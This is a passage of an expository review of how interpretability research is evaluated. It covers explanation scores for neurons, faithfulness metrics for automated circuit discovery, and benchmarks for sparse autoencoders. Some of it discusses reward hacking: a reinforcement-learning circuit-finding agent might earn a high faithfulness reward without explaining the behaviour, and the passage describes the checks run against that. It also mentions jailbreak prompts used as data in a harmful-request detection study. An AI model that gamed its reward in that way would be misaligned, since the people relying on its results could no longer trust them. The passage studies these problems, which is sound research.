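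Correlation was one of the five when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs evenly. Its score fell for 99.9% of real neurons in the extra labels test, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling. Balanced accuracy fell for 54%. This is because most neurons and features fire rarely. If a feature fires on one text in a thousand, an explanation that covers twice as many texts adds only one false positive for every 999 texts on which the feature doesn't fire, and balanced accuracy drops from 1 to 0.9995. Random extra labels are artificial, but Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced a concept with a real broader category.

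Chen (2026) reports in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that Heap and colleagues found sparse autoencoders also score well on the usual metrics when trained on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights. As with the sentiment probes on an untrained BERT, the score may be accurate, but it is not evidence that the network learned the feature in training.

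#### Scores that change with the sample

In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined whether the scores are at least consistent. They explained features of a small language model, Pythia-160M, and a larger one, Apertus-8B, and varied one part of the procedure at a time. For each score they calculated the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features:

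ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

They consider values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
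| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

When features were scored by simulation, the ten best features in one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten best in another draw from the same collection about as much as chance would predict. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. A researcher who compares two autoencoders on a single draw therefore cannot tell whether the better score reflects a better autoencoder.

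Some of this instability may be legitimate. A feature that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but the scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text. ICC is also low when most features are about equally easy to explain, even if the random error is small. Van der Ben and colleagues emphasise that they tested reliability, not validity. A score could be perfectly consistent and still favour explanations that are too broad.

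#### Answers hidden in the test data

Chen found that much of the test data can be scored without reading any explanation, just as a hypothesis-only classifier could label SNLI sentences without their premises. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their explanations, stores fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2 small. Each text is 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of activating texts. For 500 random features, Chen answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

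Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its software. When Chen instead assumed that the marks in non-activating texts were in random places, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, which was no longer clearly better than the language models' accuracy. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and so does not depend on their positions, reached 0.969. The non-activating texts had more marks on average.

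OpenAI's simulation data contain a similar clue, since each neuron's file lists its five most activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of those five texts and nowhere else gets an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 could not have used the clue because it never saw the order of the texts.

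The language models do not seem to have relied on the position of the marks in Neuronpedia's tests either. In the 11 activating texts without a mark on the ninth token, where the rule gives the wrong answer, three language models were each right 9 or 10 times. Chen also had Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, simulate 49 features on longer texts where the strongest activation could be anywhere. Jev's average score was 0.331, compared with 0.478 on the stored texts, but the features ranked similarly (rank correlation 0.73). When Chen shuffled the explanations, the score on the longer texts fell to 0.013, so Jev was using the explanations.

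Chen trained a small network on the stored texts to predict activations from a text and an explanation. It scored 0.526 on new features, while the same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the longer texts, the first network's score fell to 0.193. A simulator trained on such data may therefore be unreliable for selecting explanations.

### Repairs

The "Paris" example suggests adding harder negatives, which are texts that fit the explanation but do not activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating texts needs more work. Harder negatives would penalise broad explanations, but a test with no other negatives would exaggerate the faults of those explanations. "Paris" scores 0.5 on such a test, the same as a random guess, although it is far more informative than a guess about ordinary text. Researchers should therefore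 report results with both random and hard negatives. Test texts that a language model writes from the explanation are not enough because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, they cannot reveal activating texts that the explanation leaves out.

Harder negatives also would not remove the clues Chen found. To remove them, Chen proposes giving non-activating texts the same pattern of marks as activating ones, so that any rule based only on the marks would score 0.5. Chen derived this result mathematically but did not build the test. A simpler precaution is to report the best score achievable without the explanation, along with the score for a shuffled explanation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applies a similar correction to human evaluation by correlating people's ratings with activations instead of asking only about the most activating inputs.

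Causal tests check whether the explanation accounts for what the neuron does in the network. Bills and colleagues had already devised one, in which they replace the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and run the rest of the network. Let D be the average difference between the network's original output probabilities and those after a replacement. Then

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated activations) / D(average activation)

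The ablation score is 1 if replacing the neuron's activations with simulated ones changes nothing, and 0 if the simulator does no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues mostly used the simulation score instead, because the ablation score takes a lot of compute and the two agreed reasonably well. Gao later returned to the idea of substituting simulated activations.

Paulo and colleagues instead strengthen a feature and test whether the resulting text makes its explanation more predictable to a language model. They found a feature that causes a model to write words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Across features, the intervention score was slightly negatively correlated with the fuzzing score. The causal test therefore measures something different, and a feature could fail one test and pass the other. An intervention strong enough to make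 the model repeat one word can also score well because its effect is very easy to explain, so Paulo and colleagues compare interventions only at equal strength. Explanations were automated to cover millions of features, and Van der Ben and colleagues add that causal methods do not yet scale to that number.

### Gaming or a weak measure

Most of this evidence shows that the measure is weak. Huang and colleagues found serious errors in the first large set of explanations, before other researchers had spent years trying to raise the score. Neither Oikarinen and colleagues' tests nor the instability that van der Ben and colleagues measured involves optimisation. Chen showed that the scores can be gamed but found no clear sign that the published scorers had gamed them.

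To demonstrate gaming, researchers would have to show that optimisation raised explanations' scores without making them more accurate. They could extend the NeuronScope experiments to check this by testing each neuron's first and final explanations on evenly sampled text, hard negatives and interventions. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy before and after refinement only with the score they were optimising, so their results could reflect better explanations, lucky selection or both. There is still reason to expect gaming if researchers optimise harder against the same tests. With random negatives, an explanation loses points for every activation it misses but almost none for being too broad, so optimising the score does little to favour "Paris as a person's name" over "Paris".

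## Faithfulness scores in automated circuit discovery

Researchers who study circuits want to explain how the parts of a network work together to produce an answer, which an accurate description of one neuron does not do. They have automated much of this work too. A program searches the network for a small set of connections that reproduces a behaviour, and a faithfulness score measures how well the set reproduces it. The program often uses the same kind of score to decide which connections to keep, so a fault in the score can affect both the circuit and its evaluation.

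### How a program finds a circuit

The usual example is the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs (blocks that process each position in the text separately). The graph has about 32,000 edges, each carrying the output of one component to a later one.

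Researchers test an edge using activation patching. They write a corrupted prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the apple. Then they run the model on the original prompt but replace the activation on that edge with the one from the corrupted prompt. If the model still favours "Mary" about as strongly, the edge probably matters little.

ACDC, a method from 2023, repeats this test across the graph and permanently removes every edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The edges that survive are the circuit. Because ACDC has to run the model for each edge it tests, later methods estimate the effects instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of them from a single forward and backward pass:

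estimated effect = (original activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the later component's input changes. If the two activations differ by 0.5 and the gradient is 2, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient changes between the two activations, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between them.

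*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compared ACDC and EAP-IG on the indirect-object task. ACDC took 11,918 runs of the model to find a circuit of 211 edges. EAP-IG used far less computation, but its circuit needed 1,000 edges to be about as faithful.

### One circuit with several scores

Most researchers measure the behaviour by the logit difference, which is how much more strongly the model favours "Mary" than "John" before it converts its preferences into probabilities. They then calculate normalised faithfulness:

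faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (full-model score − corrupted score)

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A researcher keeps the circuit's edges, patches all the others with activations from the corrupted prompt, and gets a logit difference of 2.4. Faithfulness is (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.90, so the circuit appears to account for 90% of the behaviour.

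If the researcher keeps the same circuit but sets everything outside it to zero instead, the logit difference might be only 0.6. Faithfulness is then (0.6 + 3) / 6 = 0.60. Some researchers also replace the corrupted score with the score of a fully ablated model. If that model gives both names the same logit, the same circuit's faithfulness is (0.6 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 0.20.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders drew attention to this problem in 2024, in a paper whose title states that circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust. They showed that a different ablation can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods, according to Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Seth and colleagues' own library, CircuitKIT, gives a recent example. They ran six discovery methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small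 and compared the results with the 15 attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand:

| Method | Faithfulness with patching | Faithfulness with zero ablation | Share of the 15 heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

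EAP-GP, another variant of EAP, easily beats CD-T and IBCircuit with patching but loses to both with zero ablation. ACDC scores low partly because Seth and colleagues had to fit its edges into a fixed number of components.

A circuit can be faithful on average but score extremely poorly on particular sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that many of these extreme scores result from the definition of faithfulness and not from a bad circuit. In the example above, the logit difference changed by 6 between the prompts in the full model and by 5.4 in the circuit. On another sentence, it might change by only 0.2 in the full model and by 0.8 in the circuit. The error is 0.6 both times, but faithfulness is 0.90 in the first case and 4 in the second.

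### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) was a 2025 attempt to replace such individual choices with a common standard. It has two tracks, each with a public leaderboard and a private test set. Entrants in the circuit track submit either circuits of several sizes or importance scores from which the organisers build the circuits. The tasks are indirect-object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

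The organisers plot faithfulness f against the share k of edges that a circuit keeps, which prevents entrants from winning just by submitting large circuits. They calculate two scores from this curve:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, ∫ f dk. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk. Zero is best.

Researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model give the right answer, which CPR rewards. Others wanted to find every component that affects the answer, including those that work against the right one, and CMD rewards this.

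*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a CPR of 3.20 for a version of EAP-IG on indirect-object sentences in Gemma 2. A perfect copy of the model would score 1, so these circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does. The same method has a CMD of 0.04 on the same task. It must have selected different circuits for each score, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.20 would have a CMD of at least 2.20. A high CPR is therefore a poor guide to how Gemma 2 chooses a name, since it can come from leaving out components that weaken the model's preference for the right one.

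In the other track, entrants try to locate a variable, such as the country a city is in, by submitting a place in the model and a function that converts the activations there into features. The organisers change the feature and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. *MIB* reports that distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its features with supervision, did best. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons, which need no training. In the circuit track, the best methods estimated the effects of edges, as EAP does, or trained a mask to select them.

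*MIB* presents these clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. They are good evidence of progress in finding where a model does something. When a supervised method wins, that is weaker evidence of progress in understanding, since the researcher has to supply the variable, and a map trained on labels may succeed partly because of that training.

The BlackboxNLP workshop then used the benchmark for a competition with four teams and ten methods. Some of the gains were only in CPR. Mondorf's team averaged the importance scores from several methods, which raised CPR on indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43, while CMD stayed at 0.03.

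Nikankin's team removed edges whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the data. On the indirect-object task, the team's CMD (lower is better) was 0.02, barely better than EAP-IG's 0.03. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, it was 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Arad and colleagues nevertheless describe all the submissions as better than or comparable to the strongest baselines. Entrants have little left to gain on the indirect-object task because CMD is already so close to zero, and they could enter without explaining what any edge does.

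### Several circuits for one behaviour

A nearly perfect score is less informative when many circuits can achieve it. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues tested for this in networks that computed simple logical functions and were so small that the researchers could list every possible explanation. Many different circuits reproduced a network's output without error, a single circuit often had several valid interpretations, and the number of explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

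In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from an earlier sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" they should produce "D". The researchers made versions of the task from rarer and more common words and ran ACDC three times on each version in five models, which gave 75 circuits.

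Circuits for equally common words shared slightly more edges than circuits for words of different frequency, and some edges appeared only in circuits for one frequency band. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether these edges were specialised by adding them to a core of edges that every band's circuit contained. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73 points on the others, so the edges were useful for copying in general. Even three runs on the same band shared only 21% to 27% of their edges in this model, yet the resulting circuits worked about equally well on each other's test data.

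These tests can detect a real difference. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the same procedure correctly found separate circuits. The procedure could still miss specialisation at particular positions in the text or inside a component.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look much better than they are. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge of a component if at least one of its edges is in the circuit. This more generous test raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, although the circuit had not changed.

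Wu and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from unstable circuits. When they rephrased sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no edges. They infer that models use different circuits for different phrasings, and that perhaps no circuit covers a whole task, because people can phrase it in countless ways. Training models with sparse weights did not clearly help. Their inference calls for caution, because the copying experiment showed that circuits with few common edges can still do the same thing. But that experiment varied the words and not the phrasing, so both findings could be right.

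### When the worse circuit scores higher

If many circuits are acceptable, a faithfulness score should at least be higher for the better of two. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* with pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence, or how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's. To judge separately which circuit was better, they counted how often each gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts. For one task, in which the model completes a range of years and any later year is correct, they counted correct answers instead. They considered a pair misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts.

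They first took circuits other researchers had published for four language-model tasks and randomly swapped some of their components for others. When activations from other prompts were used as replacements, 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of circuits were misranked, depending on the task. Among circuits that discovery methods had found for these tasks, the rate was 13.2% for Edge-SP, which trains a mask, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

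Goodhart's law predicts a higher misranking rate after a search, since the correlation between a measure and its goal weakens among top scorers. The higher rate could also simply reflect that the searches mostly found good circuits, and small differences between good circuits are easy to misrank. Choosing the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair led to a result only about 1 to 2 percentage points worse on the separate standard, on average.

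Zero ablation did much worse. On the task about years, it misranked 53.4% of the pairs of edited circuits, and the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to "context distortion". Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. Deleting words for ERASER caused a similar problem, because it produced text unlike the classifier's training data. A circuit may score well because it still works on unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some original activations outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 cases they only had to restore about 5% of the places where the circuits received outside input. They tried up to 50 sets of activations per pair, so luck may explain some corrections, although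 each successful set also had to work on new prompts.

A faithfulness score that misranks circuits is not always wrong. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60 and "John" 0.40, while one circuit gives "Mary" 0.90 and another gives her 0.49. Only the first circuit has the same top answer as the model, but its KL divergence is 0.31, compared with 0.02 for the second. Someone who wants to reproduce the model's uncertainty could reasonably choose the second circuit. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that answer agreement and KL divergence can differ in this way, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its real mechanism.

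### An agent rewarded for faithfulness

Khadka's *MechRL* optimises faithfulness more directly than the other methods. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG considers most important for a behaviour and removes edges until it decides to stop. Its reward at each step is the change in

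w × (1 − k / 3,000) − λ × max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f is faithfulness and τ is the target for f. The constants w and λ set the importance of a small circuit and of missing the target. With w = 1, λ = 10 and τ = 0.90, for example, a circuit with 600 edges and a faithfulness of 0.92 is worth 0.8. Cutting it to 300 edges at the cost of lowering faithfulness to 0.85 would reduce its value to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

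Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours and tested it on seven new ones. An agent trained this way might learn to find circuits that earn a high reward without explaining the behaviour, which is known as reward hacking. Khadka therefore made three checks:

- Known components: does the circuit contain the components that earlier researchers had identified? On the six new behaviours with such a list, the circuits contained 42 of 44.
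- Necessity: does the behaviour disappear when the circuit is removed from the model? Faithfulness fell to about zero in every case.
- Specificity: does a random circuit of the same size fail? Every random circuit had a faithfulness of about zero.

The results are good evidence against crude reward hacking, but the checks are not very demanding. The circuits had 480 to 1,175 edges in a model with only 156 heads and MLPs, so they could include most of the known components along with many irrelevant ones. After further training, the agent reached a faithfulness of 0.99 on predicting pronouns such as "he" with 390 edges, while ACDC reached 0.94 with 67. The necessity and specificity checks also use the same patching as the reward, so context distortion could affect all three.

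These checks also do not identify a unique circuit. All 75 of Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits beat 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing any one of them lowered the model's accuracy to less than half a percent. Yet many of these circuits shared few edges.

The method also influenced which behaviours Khadka studied. Khadka left out induction, which has one of the best-known circuits in the field, because a faithful version of the circuit in GPT-2 small would have required about 16,000 candidate edges, too many for the agent. If other researchers make the same choice, automated discovery will look most successful on behaviours with compact circuits.

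### Using several tests together

Defenders of faithfulness scores can reply that nobody has to rely on one number. CircuitKIT reports six measures: faithfulness with patching, faithfulness with ablation, whether new data lead to the same circuit, whether the score holds when the prompts change, whether the circuit beats random ones, and whether it works on a related task. Reporting all six makes it harder to present a fragile result as a solid one.

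The six measures provide no rule for handling conflicting evidence. CD-T scored 0.89 and 1.00 for faithfulness on the indirect-object task but found none of the 15 known heads, because it mostly selected MLPs. Either CD-T missed the mechanism or the list of heads is incomplete. Published circuits are not always a good standard. Geng and colleagues found that a well-known circuit for completing Python documentation gave the same answer as its model on only 34% of new prompts, and several automated methods found slightly better circuits.

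InterpBench avoids this difficulty with small transformers, each trained to use a known circuit. *MIB* includes a similar network for indirect-object sentences, and scores each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Arad and colleagues list 0.78 for a version of EAP that replaces activations with averages, and 0.71 for the EAP-IG version that takes its gradients along a path between the two inputs. But on GPT-2 small, the EAP version had a much worse CMD, 0.29 compared with 0.03. Another version of EAP-IG did well on both measures, with 0.81 and 0.03. The two measures were taken on different networks, and the CMD test used activations from corrupted prompts, which puts a method based on averages at a disadvantage. Still, methods with a better CMD were not always better at identifying the true edges.

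Success on known circuits may not carry over to the ordinary language models that researchers most want to explain. In Geng and colleagues' study, 8.7% of pairs of discovered circuits were misranked in InterpBench networks, whose circuits are known, compared with 18.0% in ordinary language models.

None of these tests requires anyone to say what a circuit computes. Khadka states that *MechRL* automates the search for circuits, not their interpretation. Its circuit for indirect-object sentences has 1,123 edges and a faithfulness of 0.96, but the list of edges does not explain how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary". Casper could show the limits of Wang and colleagues' rule about repeated names with a single example because the rule predicted particular answers. Researchers cannot derive such predictions from the 1,123 edges until they work out what the edges do.

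## Sparse autoencoders against methods trained on labels

A circuit's edges are hard to interpret partly because the components they connect often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would be better building blocks, each with one clear meaning. They designed many kinds of SAE but could not check any against the features a language model uses, because nobody has a list of those features. They mostly compared SAEs on the two quantities that training already optimised.

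### Reconstruction and sparsity as targets

An SAE converts an activation x into a long list of feature activations h, most of which are zero, and converts h back into an approximation of the original, x̂. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total strength of the active features, which pushes the SAE to use few of them, and λ sets how much this matters. Researchers plot the error against L0, the average number of active features. They also put the reconstruction into the language model in place of the original activation and calculate

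loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the SAE recovers (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 95% of the loss.

These scores need no labels and work for any SAE. A new design counted as progress if it had a lower error at the same L0. For example, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) claimed a "Pareto improvement", meaning a gain on one quantity without worsening the other.

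Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited features could keep a separate feature for every activation. It would get the best possible sparsity and reconstruction scores, because it would use one feature at a time and reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it wouldn't explain anything.

Real SAEs have a milder problem called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mammals and another for pigs, so a mention of a pig activates both. The SAE can use one fewer activation by building the mammal direction into the pig feature and leaving the mammal feature inactive on pigs. If 5 of every 100 mentions of mammals are pigs, total activations fall from 105 to 100, while the reconstruction stays the same. Training has improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction without any researcher trying to game it, but anyone who uses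 the mammal feature to detect mammals now misses every pig.

To find out how much this matters, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models and scored them on eight measures. Several of these use labelled concepts, including the following three:

- Sparse probing selects the few features whose activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a probe on those alone.
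- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender. It sets the features most associated with gender to zero and measures how well the classifier then recognises professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets the features for one class to zero and checks that the probe for that class gets worse while the probes for other classes do not.

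Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction when few features were active, but did best on five of the eight measures in the range of L0 that researchers normally use. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated explanation scores in every design, but made absorption clearly worse in all except Matryoshka. A researcher who relied on reconstruction would therefore have chosen designs and sizes that separated concepts less well.

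In May 2026, David Chanin, who had helped build the benchmark, reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that some of its measures were unreliable too. Chanin scored a single SAE five times with different random seeds. Its TPP score with 50 features removed averaged 0.094, but two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the comparison to be trustworthy. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin then trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the four with any confidence, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures.

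The noise in SCR and TPP weakens part of the case against reconstruction. A noisy measure correlates poorly with everything, so reconstruction might fail to predict SCR and TPP even if it were a good guide to quality. SCR and TPP are also two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs won. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, on which the designs differed substantially. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of the benchmark's original five.

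### Probing with difficult data

Those 113 datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared SAEs with the methods people would otherwise use. Each dataset is a yes-or-no classification task, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. The researchers expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor, because flaws in the data should have less effect on a probe limited to a few meaningful features.

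They trained five ordinary baselines, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between positive and negative examples. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

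An SAE that wins on a few datasets may have won by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues simulated having to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each dataset, they selected the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test AUC, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the result because the winning method's lead on validation data is partly due to chance.

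They then made the data worse in four ways:

- Scarcity: they used as few as two training examples.
- Imbalance: they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- Noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- Shift: on eight datasets, they changed the test examples, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

Validation data are a poor guide to test performance when the labels are wrong or the test examples differ from the training examples, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression under label noise and distribution shift. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement under data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise, and generally did worse than logistic regression under distribution shift. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only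 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French.

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. On 60 of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, this change raised the share that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that could also use the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared in this way once they had found a strong baseline, although they wanted SAEs to win.

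In the same study, Kantamneni and colleagues also checked the reconstruction target without relying on SCR or TPP, by comparing probes built on eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer SAEs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that probing is itself a proxy, and that even a perfect list of a model's features might improve a probe only a little.

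### Harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, reported results on a task with more practical importance, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were a step towards ambitious goals such as detecting deception.

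The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to do an innocent task with it, such as counting its words. The test set used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks, so a probe could not succeed by memorising those it had seen in training.

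A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar test prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features fitted it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Some of the information was missing from the original SAE's reconstructions, on which a linear probe's AUC was 0.0018 lower for familiar prompts and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones.

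With the baseline above 0.999, no method could have beaten it by a useful margin. Smith and colleagues would have found a close second encouraging, but SAEs did not achieve that. The researchers found this failure hard to interpret. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or they might have represented misleading clues as clearly as real ones, so that restricting a probe to SAE features would not steer it towards the real ones.

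SAEs also helped clean the training data for the linear probe that outperformed them. When the team looked for the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts, one seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe could not learn them.

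This result, together with similar failures elsewhere, led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority and to suggest that the field had invested too much in it. They kept SAEs as one tool among others, but recommended that future work spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

### AxBench

Researchers had used SAE features to detect concepts, and had also strengthened them to steer what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses. Its concepts came from the automated descriptions of Google DeepMind's public SAE features, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

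A language model then wrote most of the labelled data. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive training examples by answering random instructions in a way that included the concept. The 72 negative examples were the Gemma model's ordinary answers to other instructions. The test set for detection also had hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, a hard negative might mention a dental bridge.

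For steering, each method had to make Gemma work the concept into its answers to ten instructions. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and is 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer that includes the concept awkwardly but is otherwise perfect gets 3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. One that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" gets 0 if the judge gives it no credit for following the instruction. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on the other five.

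Difference in means is the simplest of the methods trained on labels. It subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones, and uses the result both to detect the concept and to steer. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a single direction that has to do both jobs. Its training rewards it for making the positive answers more probable when the direction is added to the activations. These are the average scores:

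| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with a feature chosen by labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

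The SAEs lost badly on detection, but one of the methods that beat them, the word-count classifier, used no activations and still came within 0.03 of the best method. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical biases in text that language models write. A trained detector might also gain points by recognising which model wrote an example, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones. This would not help with the hard negatives. An SAE feature that was not trained on these examples cannot learn such patterns from them.

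The feature descriptions were also part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the training examples instead of the descriptions, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that automated descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The detection score for features chosen by description therefore depended on the descriptions as much as on the SAEs.

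Training on labels did not guarantee good steering. The linear probe was excellent at detecting concepts but steered worse than the SAEs. Choosing SAE features by their detection accuracy did not improve steering either. A direction that detects a concept is evidently not always one that the model uses to write about it.

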